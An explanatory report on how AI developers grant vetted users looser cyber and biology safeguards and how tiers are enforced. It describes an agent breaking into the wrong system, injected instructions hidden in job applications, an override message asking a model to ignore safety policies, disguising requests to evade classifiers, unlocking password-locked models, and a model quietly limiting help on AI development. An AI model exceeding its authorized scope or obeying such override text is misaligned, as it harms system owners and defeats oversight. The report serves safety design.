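Models that refuse less also pose a risk when users mean no harm, because an agent willing to break into systems may break into the wrong one, as OpenAI's own models did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained, partly on a simulation of the incident, to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have a separate automatic reviewer check actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them.

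### One request at three levels

In May 2026, before OpenAI introduced the names Blue and Red, its three levels were the default GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published that month, gives an example request about a serious flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The toolkit's developers had already announced the flaw in December 2025.

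The user first asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with notes. At the default level, the system could flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and tell the user how to apply for Trusted Access. The model could instead decline to write the exploit but offer safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for spotting attacks in server logs. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on, and notes that included ways to reduce the risk. It then offered to add a patched version for comparison.

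The user then asked for the exploit to be tried on a live server at a given address. With Trusted Access, the model now refused and offered a plan for checking the user's own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program to carry out the test, ran it against a practice server, and reported that it had got in.

In this example, the model provides dangerous knowledge at the middle level and also takes dangerous actions at the top level. The second refusal protects less than it seems to, because a user with Trusted Access already had a working exploit and could have run it on the live server by hand. The refusal would still slow down an attacker who lacked the skill to do that or who wanted to attack thousands of servers at once. The boundary between the levels has probably moved since then. By late November OpenAI listed proof-of-concept exploits under Red, so a Blue member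 who sent the first request might now get a different answer.

Neither request mentions who owned the server or whether the owner had agreed to a test. At the top level, the model went ahead anyway because the user's tier took the place of that evidence. OpenAI says that before it widens access, it needs to be surer of the user's identity, which systems the user is targeting, and whether the user has permission to test them. Vetting an applicant helps mainly with identity. It can establish that the penetration tester is a real professional, but not that she has permission to attack a particular server at a particular time.

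### Head starts and finished results

Google's Fairwind Program looks more like Project Glasswing than like Daybreak. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced it in September as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the programme's priority defenders. SC Media reports that members could at launch use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for spotting vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, a set of tools for finding and patching them.

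On October 1, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model, and offered it first to a select group of Fairwind members, without its cyber guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

Argon's launch combined a head start with relaxed safeguards, two advantages that can exist separately. A head start gives defenders time to fix flaws until everyone else gets the model or a rival releases a similar one. Relaxed safeguards stay useful for as long as the public version keeps its restrictions. A hospital that wants to patch its software before attackers find the flaws may need only the head start, whereas a penetration tester needs ongoing access to a model that will write exploits.

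Many defenders don't need direct access to the model, because they only want the results. In August Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The customer chooses the code and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but can't give Mythos any other instructions. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way. It reasons that direct access carries the greatest risk, since a malicious user can then try to steer the model towards something harmful.

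Unix has a similar arrangement for passwords. Ordinary users can't edit the file that stores them, but they can run a small program that has root's powers and changes only their own password. They benefit from those powers without getting them directly. The comparison isn't perfect, because a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. A thief could submit code stolen from a company, so the service is safe only if customers scan code that belongs to them. Even so, a list of flaws would help a thief less than a model that would turn each flaw into an exploit.

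Companies with approved access from Anthropic can apply to use it in a defensive product for their customers, provided the customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely, which would in effect give the company's tier of access to people Anthropic hasn't checked. OpenAI also bans members from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders, although it has a separate partner programme for such work.

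### Switching the extra powers on

Approval usually has no effect until access is turned on. At OpenAI, an organization's administrator must first turn Daybreak on for particular users or for particular projects, which are separate compartments within a developer's API account. The user then turns it on for a request. In Codex this setting is off by default, so every request gets standard safeguards until the user changes it.

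Programs that use OpenAI's Responses API can set the level in each request to standard, Blue or Red. The level and the model are separate settings, so choosing Red doesn't select GPT-6 Cyber. The program must also specify that model, and the organization needs separate approval for it.

If a request to one of the earlier models named no level, OpenAI gave it the highest tier available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards. Suppose the penetration tester's firm has a project with Red access, and a colleague uses the same project for a program that summarizes job applications. Under the old rule, the program would handle every application with Red's reduced refusals because of the project it ran in. If an applicant had hidden an instruction to write an attack, the model would be more likely to obey it. This is ambient authority, and the new rule removes it unless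 the colleague explicitly asks for Red. The new rule is also a fail-safe default, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Older models still follow the old rule in some older versions of OpenAI's software.

Anthropic's controls are coarser. An administrator assigns a tier to a role on the Enterprise plan, or to a non-default workspace in the Console. The tier applies to everyone in that role or workspace, and Anthropic's instructions include no switch for individual requests. On the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, approval turns access on automatically, and on a Team plan it does so for every user. An independent researcher with Defense Access on a Pro plan therefore has reduced cyber safeguards even for unrelated tasks. Anthropic advises organizations with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to reserve Specialized Access for the few people whose work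 is still blocked under Red Team Access. Like giving an administrator a second account for risky work, this is safer than using one powerful account for everything, but it depends on people using the right account.

OpenAI's version is closer to sudo. Its approvals and the administrator's settings work like sudo's rule file, and turning on Daybreak is like typing "sudo" before a command. But sudo usually requires a password, while OpenAI's instructions don't mention a fresh identity check when a user turns Daybreak on, so a stranger at the tester's unlocked laptop could probably turn it on too.

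The powers are also much broader than they need to be. Sudo's rules can limit a user to particular programs, while Red relaxes safeguards across a whole field. The tester's contract covers only an exploit for one client's server, but she can't ask for permission limited to that. "Off by default" also doesn't guarantee that somebody decides each time to turn the powers on. A developer can write the Red setting into a program once, or turn Daybreak on in the configuration of Codex's command-line version, and later requests will use it automatically.

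Like a confirmation step, the switch should help against accidents and hidden instructions but not against a member who intends harm. It may still help investigators by showing that the member chose Red for a particular request. Someone who takes over an approved account can also flip the switch, so OpenAI relies on hardware keys to prevent such takeovers.

OpenAI's documents on Daybreak contain no figures on whether leaving the switch off by default reduces misuse, and Anthropic's programme page has none for its own role and workspace settings. OpenAI could roughly compare how often its monitors flag requests from the same organizations before and after they move to Terra. Any drop might come from the new model rather than the new default, so a better test would keep the model the same and change the default for a random half of the approved projects. For honest users, the switch means one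 extra click, and a puzzling refusal when they forget it, so it would be worth having even if it prevented only a little misuse.

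## How do biologists and AI safety researchers obtain wider access?

All four of OpenAI's routes to wider biology access go through an institution, company or research team, which has to answer for the scientists who use the model. A biologist who works alone therefore can't apply independently, though an independent security analyst can apply for the lowest cyber tier at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four routes

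| Route | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | Governance, biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed answers to dual-use questions |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose research fits their mission | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, proposed uses | Use of OpenAI's general models for approved biology work; OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards it relaxes |
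| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organizations worldwide; laboratories at US universities | Public benefit, safety oversight, control over who has access | A specialist biology model, with safeguards that depend on the tier |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defensive tools; some US and allied government bodies | The team, and the public benefit of its project | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for the developers it sponsors |

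According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get fuller answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponization and monitors for abuse. Institutions must request an application from their OpenAI account representative, so this route is in practice for existing customers.

The second route relies heavily on the contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The organization may use its access only for the activities in its approved application, such as vaccine development or supervised teaching. The contract also covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party sues, the organization generally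 has to pay OpenAI's costs, which gives it a reason to supervise its scientists.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's separate family of models for the life sciences. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the first version beat the general GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as finding papers and designing laboratory protocols. When it predicted what unpublished RNA sequences do, the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. OpenAI launched the model for US customers in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11.

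OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It combines an older model with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier work and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A laboratory with Discovery approval needs another review to move up to Research.

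Before a scientist can use the model, a verified member of the organization must apply and describe the research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorizes activation, and then someone must give individual scientists permission. During the preview, the applicant also had to pass a government ID check, and OpenAI's *Request access* listed least privilege and prompt withdrawal of access among the conditions for the organization.

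OpenAI tells Enterprise administrators to leave the model off by default and turn it on only for a role that contains approved users. Permissions add up across roles, so a scientist who holds a role with the model turned on can use it even if another of their roles has it turned off.

At US universities, the head of a laboratory can apply for an academic plan with free seats but no API access. Approval doesn't extend to everyone with a university email address.

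OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access to the same model. By that description, members save money but don't get looser safeguards than other Rosalind customers. Early members include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software to catch dangerous DNA orders, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures.

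### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which is separate from its cyber program, gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic developed it with the US government and enrolled the first participants in August 2026. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organizations. By November, life scientists could apply for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

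All of Anthropic's other safeguards still apply to these scientists, so a virologist in the programme can't get a software exploit. A single rank of trusted user would be simpler to run, but a thief who stole a penetration tester's password would then get help with pathogens as well.

Scientists can also verify their identity with Anthropic without getting looser safeguards. *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted seats and required heads of laboratories to verify their position to get them. At launch, biologists and chemists on this plan were still limited to Opus models. Anthropic's AI for Science programme provides free credits and screens projects for biosecurity risks, but it doesn't provide access to nonpublic models.

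In November 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but required academics to apply for the trained weights and use them only for non-commercial work. Google's parent company also owns a drug-discovery business, so the non-commercial condition probably had at least as much to do with competition as with weapons.

### Why the institution matters so much

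Developers can often release a patch for a serious web server flaw within days, even if some owners are slow to install it, but there is no equivalent for human bodies. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a vaccine funder with access to GPT-Rosalind, has an ambitious goal of enabling the world to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A contagious pathogen could kill people in many countries in that time. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* therefore rejects waiting for a biological incident before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

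In the earlier formula, this means a larger H and a smaller tolerable share of malicious users. An identity check alone is unlikely to get that share low enough, so the developer also wants to know what the applicant works on and who would notice if they misused the model. The request itself often won't show whether the applicant is malicious. Anthropic points out, for example, that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

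A laboratory can supply some of the missing evidence. Many universities have biosafety officers and committees that review risky experiments before they start. The developer can check for this oversight instead of building its own. However, the committees mostly review physical experiments, so a scientist who only designs molecules on a computer may never need their approval.

Institutional vetting also works badly if the institution is the danger. A government weapons laboratory could pass vetting with excellent locks, background checks and a biosafety officer. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

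Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases from 2026 of dual-use biology that could have helped weapons development. The users were researchers, and Anthropic banned accounts. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic didn't name the researchers or their institutions, so outsiders can't tell whether those institutions would have passed a verified-access check. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including biology, and with one exception none of it involved Fable or Mythos models. Sending biologists to a weaker model evidently doesn't remove the need to monitor their use.

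### Two older systems for vetting biologists

Companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers for years. A careful company compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It also checks that the customer exists, belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the DNA. If the sequence matches something dangerous, the company asks more questions before deciding whether to ship. US government guidance recommended these steps in 2010 but didn't require them.

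Tests of this screening have gone badly. In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a short, slightly altered piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London home. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that they had used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. Even if 36 had refused, an attacker could have ordered from the other two. AI developers face the same problem whenever a less careful company offers an equally capable model.

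Sequence checks can also become outdated. Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Screening software missed many of them. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A safeguard classifier can similarly miss a reworded request. These weaknesses are one reason to check the customer as well as the order.

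The US select agent rules are much stricter. They cover a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. A laboratory has to register with the government before it can hold any of them, name an official responsible for compliance, and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records, and each approval expires. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory also has to assess whether its staff are suitable and keep assessing them.

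The government added the suitability rules after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job included working with anthrax. Ivins died before he could be tried, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle where the spores came from. If the department was right, checking that people entering the laboratory were authorized would not have stopped the attack, because Ivins was. Cases like this are why OpenAI asks about insider threats.

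Accidents also happened under the rules. Between 2004 and 2015, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground sent live anthrax, which its staff believed they had killed, to 194 laboratories and contractors. In a 2017 report on high-containment laboratories, the Government Accountability Office found that the oversight programme was not fully independent, because the two agencies that ran it also had laboratories that it supervised. Experts told the office that inspectors spent too much time counting vials, which gives limited protection because someone can take a tiny sample and grow more.

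AI developers can borrow the methods for vetting people more easily than the methods for guarding material. An inspector can look for a missing vial, but someone who copies a model's answer leaves the original in place. The laboratory also faces inspectors and criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI's terms are a private contract. But a leaked answer may be less dangerous than a stolen sample, because making a pathogen takes much more than knowing the recipe.

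Developers could also copy the narrower scope of the select agent rules, under which a registration covers particular agents, activities and places. Rosalind Research covers frontier biology in general, so an institution that studies plant genes may get help it doesn't need with human viruses. OpenAI's contract for its general models limits members to their approved projects, but the contract alone can't stop the model from answering an unrelated question.

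### Access for people who test the models

AI safety researchers often need a model with its safeguards off because a refusal can look like a lack of skill. In one computer-use test, for example, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened. Anthropic has described trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. With the safeguards on, the trials would mostly have measured how often Claude refused.

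Hidden limits are even worse for this kind of research. In June 2026 users learned that Fable 5 would, without notice, give less effective help with developing frontier AI models. Willison (2026) describes a huge outcry, after which Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Until then, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model was weak or had been limited.

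Government institutes get access by agreement with the developers. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving the UK AI Security Institute models with some guardrails removed, along with unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also switched off particular protections so that the institute could test the others separately. This access is unusually deep but depends on the company's cooperation.

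Independent researchers more often work on the public model and try to break its safeguards, which have to be on for this work. Anthropic pays substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. It manually vetted the users its 2025 plan exempted from classifiers, checking whether their organization was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

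A tester without such an arrangement may lose their account or be sued, because a good jailbreak test looks like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. To keep out impostors, the company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, or offer suspended researchers a fair appeal.

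Security research offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main US hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a company's promise not to sue wouldn't bind prosecutors, so testers would need both protections.

Safe harbours are easiest to justify when a test's results would be hard to misuse, as with evidence that a model gives biased answers. In biology, a successful test might produce a working protocol for a toxin, and a promise not to sue would not stop it from spreading. A company could reduce this danger by having outsiders test its safeguards with harmless stand-ins for the forbidden questions and leaving the real questions to a few vetted laboratories and government institutes.

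## Which part of the system enforces a tier?

Suppose a developer has approved the penetration tester and turned the thief away. When both ask for the same exploit, some part of the system has to act on that decision. The developer could tell the model who is asking and rely on it to respond accordingly, or loosen a filter outside the model for the tester. The developer could also send her requests to a different model, or build a single model and turn on its dangerous knowledge only for her.

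Looking up the tier is easy because the developer's records show who has passed which check. Deciding which requests the tier covers is much harder, and a system that leaves both jobs to a language model can get both wrong.

### Telling the model who is asking

A developer can write the user's role into the prompt ("this user is an approved penetration tester") and train the model to act on it. But an attacker can type the same sentence, so the model has to distinguish the developer's text from the user's. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source.

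OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks root rules first, then system messages from OpenAI, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions. Guidelines rank last and are defaults, such as tone, that context alone can override. Web pages, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it.

Under OpenAI's rules, a prompt alone can't give the tester everything her tier is meant to allow. The system level would otherwise suit a tier, because OpenAI created it partly to vary the rules with facts about the user, such as age. OpenAI could check the tester and report the result in a system message, which no user could overrule. But the ban on detailed instructions for dangerous activities is a root rule, which system messages can't lift. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should still refuse after receiving a system message about a "safety testing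 mode" with an instruction to ignore all safety policies. OpenAI acknowledges that models without such limits are useful for testing, but it doesn't want a system message to turn a public model into one. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but none of the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns the ranking.

Anthropic ranks itself above operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and ranks operators above users. An operator can let its users do more than the default, but can't give them more trust than it has itself. A security firm could therefore tell Claude that its users are professionals, and the arrangement would be as reliable as the firm's checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic also wants Claude to put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when they conflict, so Claude might still refuse some requests from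 those users. The full document, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), covers "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic has some specialized models that don't fully fit it, so a model could have different rules.

Models follow these rankings unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gave 32 model configurations 2,323 tasks with conflicting instructions. In one, the system message bans the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6% of its conflicts with a user, but followed the user in only 69.6% of conflicts with instructions in a tool's output. Some scored far higher, including GPT-5.4 with 98.3% on the first kind of conflict and Claude Opus 4.6 with 100% on the second.

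The wording of a rule greatly affected how often models obeyed it. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses that included an order to ignore attempts to override the rule, average obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2% on comparable tasks. Models obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. A lower tier that consists of broad prohibitions may therefore be hard to enforce, although the study tested general rule-following rather than access tiers.

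The thief can also try again. If a rule held 98.3% of the time on each independent attempt, he would have about an even chance of breaking it within 41 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer might notice him, but 98.3% is still a poor rate for access control, even if it sounds excellent for a customer service bot.

A model can also go wrong when nobody is trying to misuse it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 everyday prompts without tricks. GPT-5 Thinking did best, following the Model Spec 89% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance.

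Some models don't have the intended ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some were unaffected by where an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B usually sided with the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By pushing that activity in a particular direction, they raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. Developers might one day strengthen the ranking by changing a model's internal activity, but this result covers only one small model and four conflicts over things such as formatting and style.

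### Different answers for different roles

None of these tests gave different users different permissions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) did so in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions about databases, and created four roles for each database. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns, and the fourth very little. A model received a question, the database's structure and the asker's permissions. It had to write a database query in SQL if the asker was allowed to see everything the answer required, and otherwise reply "Access Denied".

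The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model decided whether to allow the question and wrote the query in a single step. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. For the third, they fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. The table gives F1 scores for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system either lets forbidden queries through or blocks permitted ones.

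| Design | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Separate checker | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, which supplied the training examples, but much of the benefit disappeared on BIRD, where the databases are larger and the permissions longer. A separate checker held up better, provided the checking model was strong. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. When Mistral, a weaker model, checked its own queries on Spider, the score was only 0.66.

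Every design did worse with long permission lists. On BIRD, a pair of GPT-4o-mini models wrongly allowed 5.5% of queries under short lists and 33.0% under long ones, which averaged about 23,000 characters. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

These models are weak by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But to get the correct answer to each question, Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in a known query with the role's permissions. A hospital that wants to keep medical records from an office clerk should leave the final decision to a program like that, or to the database itself. The penetration tester's request is harder because an exploit has no list of columns to compare with her permissions, so a model has to judge what she is asking for.

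### A filter that knows the account

With a safeguard classifier, the developer can at least avoid relying on the model to judge who the user is. Each request arrives with a login or an API key, which ordinary software uses to look up the tier. The classifier sorts the request into a category, and a table of rules determines whether that tier is allowed that category. Users can't change the tier on their account by lying about themselves in a prompt.

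OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has combined automated classifiers with the model's own refusals from the start. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and added classifiers that look for suspicious activity. By May 2026, approved members were getting fewer refusals from the classifiers. OpenAI tells customers to distinguish a system-level message, which can block, slow or reroute a request, from a refusal by the model itself. After an administrator changes a project's Daybreak settings, the project needs a new API key or refreshed credentials before the change is tested. This suggests that the permission is attached to the credentials rather than the conversation.

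This arrangement is easy to change. If a customer leaves the programme, the developer can edit one record without retraining anything. The developer can also check the log to see which rule blocked a request, and can give a malware analyst and a penetration tester access to different categories of answer from the same model.

The classifier's judgement is the weak point. It has to process many requests quickly, so developers often make it smaller than the model it protects. Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit this gap, for example by disguising a request in a way that the larger model can decode but the classifier can't. Filters can still help a great deal. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that its constitutional classifiers had cut the success rate of a set of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When it invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through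 all eight levels. Those classifiers applied one rule to everybody, but a tiered filter would have to recognize the same disguised requests.

### When loosening the filter isn't enough

Loosening a filter also doesn't stop the model itself from refusing requests. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never completed the advanced security requests in OpenAI's August 2026 test. The full results also cover Daybreak Blue and an older cyber model.

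| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The first two rows describe Sol with and without OpenAI's outer guardrails. A request has to get past both the filter and the model's training, and Sol refused nearly everything even without the filter. On these requests, the refusals come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. The last row shows what happens when OpenAI changes the weights.

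The test can't show how well the filter works on its own, because Sol refused so many requests that the filter had little left to stop. The filter might have blocked most of the same requests if Sol had been willing to answer them. OpenAI also wrote the test and built it from requests that a cautious model is especially likely to refuse, so it provides little evidence about malware analysis or incident response, which Blue is meant for. The test counts how often a model complies with a request, and a response can count as compliant without containing a working exploit.

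Loosening something outside the weights evidently did make a difference for an easier request, the React exploit in OpenAI's example from May. GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit with Trusted Access but not at the default level. It's a little odd that the default model itself sometimes declined, since approved users were supposed to have the same model with looser filters. Perhaps its answers vary from one attempt to the next, or perhaps OpenAI also gives the model some sign of the user's tier.

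### Sending approved users to a different model

If the refusal is in the weights, the developer can route approved users to a permissive model, and ordinary software can again check identity. In OpenAI's API last summer, the name for Blue pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that other customers used, and the name for Red pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. An organization without Red approval couldn't get access to GPT-5.6-Cyber through prompting.

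The developer then has another model to train, test and maintain, and may need several attempts to get it right. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused over two-fifths of the requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers complained about it before OpenAI released its successor. Wybitul thinks a full set of separate models would be impractical, because a developer might need dozens to cover every combination of permissions. Two or three are manageable, which may be one reason OpenAI's tiers cover such broad kinds of work.

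A permissive model also refuses fewer requests from everyone who reaches it, including a thief who takes over an approved tester's account. The developer can still put a filter in front of the model, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards on Red, but the filter has to catch most of what the model no longer refuses.

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still contains extensive knowledge of how to break into computers. Sol completed almost none of the plain requests in the August test, but it refused only 59% of the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The two sets of prompts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that refusals trained into the weights work much better against people who ask plainly than against people who know how to trick a model.

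Wybitul describes a stricter version, in which the public model never has the restricted knowledge, so no trick can extract it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted attempts to put the knowledge back with as many as 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no damage to unrelated skills. But the models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an assistant with a search engine might find much of what its developer left out.

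### Knowledge that switches on

A developer wouldn't need to train a separate model for each tier if they could keep sensitive knowledge in one removable part of a network. Training normally spreads that knowledge across the network. After each prediction, the training algorithm measures the error and uses the gradient to compute a small change to each weight that would reduce it. A sentence about viruses can therefore alter weights that also help with cookery or French.

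Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where the changes go. In a simplified form, each training step becomes

new weights = old weights − η × m(x) × gradient

Here η is the size of the step, x is the training text, and m(x) is a mask that gives each weight a 1, which lets the change through, or a 0, which blocks it. If x is about virology, the mask can be 1 for a reserved block of weights and 0 everywhere else, so that whatever the network learns from that text ends up in the block. The developer can later delete the block, which should remove most of what the network learned about virology. To enforce a tier, the developer would instead keep the block and load it only for approved virologists.

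In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on simple children's stories, routed the ones about forests into extra units, and then deleted those units. The model became worse at forest stories in particular. The method also worked when they had labelled only some of the forest stories, because related unlabelled material tended to end up in the same units. This matters because no developer can label every dangerous sentence on the internet.

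Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. When some labels were wrong, the new method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common unlearning method that edits an already trained model. The results are encouraging, but the models were tiny compared with the ones people use for exploits or drug design.

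Wybitul, who also worked on the original gradient routing paper, suggests using the blocks to trigger access checks. The developer would first remove sensitive knowledge from a model and then train a new model to imitate it, with a small expert module for each restricted subject. When a question about viruses activated the virology module, software outside the model would check the user's credentials and stop the answer if they were missing. An attacker who kept the module from activating would avoid the check but also lose the module's knowledge. Wybitul hasn't tested the idea.

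Other researchers have added removable parts to a finished model instead. Klisura and colleagues describe AdapterSwap, which ties access levels to adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can combine when a request arrives. This method requires clear boundaries between subjects, and the developer must maintain a growing collection of adapters. The internal privilege levels proposed in *No More, No Less* also have some experimental support, since they weakened chosen skills in tests with limited damage to others.

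### Passwords inside the prompt

A model can also learn a lock without storing the knowledge separately. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues made password-locked models in 2024 to test whether safety testers could uncover hidden skills. They trained each model to perform like a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Anyone who could train the model further could easily break the lock. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full skill, and sometimes unlocked other skills too.

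This is a serious problem for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. A thief who can only send prompts to a company's servers has fewer options, although he might be able to bypass the restrictions if the service lets customers fine-tune a model.

SudoLM, which Qin Liu and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a similar lock for access control. They trained models to use restricted knowledge only when the prompt contained a secret key, and tested this with medical knowledge and facts about invented authors. The key resembles a capability token because anyone who has it can use the knowledge. But the model is trained to recognize one particular key, so if an approved user posts it online, the developer may have to retrain the model to replace it. It would be safer to keep the key on the developer's server, which could look up the user's account and add the key to approved requests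 without showing it to the user. Even then, the model would only be trained to withhold the knowledge when the key is missing, and a good jailbreak might still extract it.

These methods will probably work better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove many facts about viruses and still have a good general assistant. Exploit writing is harder to isolate because it relies on the same understanding of programs that an ordinary programmer needs to fix a bug. A company that withheld all of that understanding from the thief would also have to withhold it from millions of legitimate programmers.

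## What does verification prove, and how has it failed?

A filter or a separate model can enforce a tier perfectly and still give a thief his exploit, if the developer's records list him as a penetration tester. Before relaxing its safeguards for the real tester, a developer would ideally know five things about her:

- she is a real person
- she works for the firm she names
- she has the skill to do the job
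- the target's owner has authorized her to test it
- she means well.

Developers can check identity, employment and skill fairly well. For authorization they mostly take the applicant's word, and no document proves good intentions.

### What each check supports

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | The applicant is a real person who matches the document | Employer, skill, authorization, intent |
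| Business registration | The organization exists | Whether the applicant works there; skill, authorization, intent |
| Professional certificate | The holder once passed a test of skill | Whether they use the skill lawfully |
| Attestation (a formal statement by the applicant) | The applicant has taken responsibility for a claim | Whether the claim is true |
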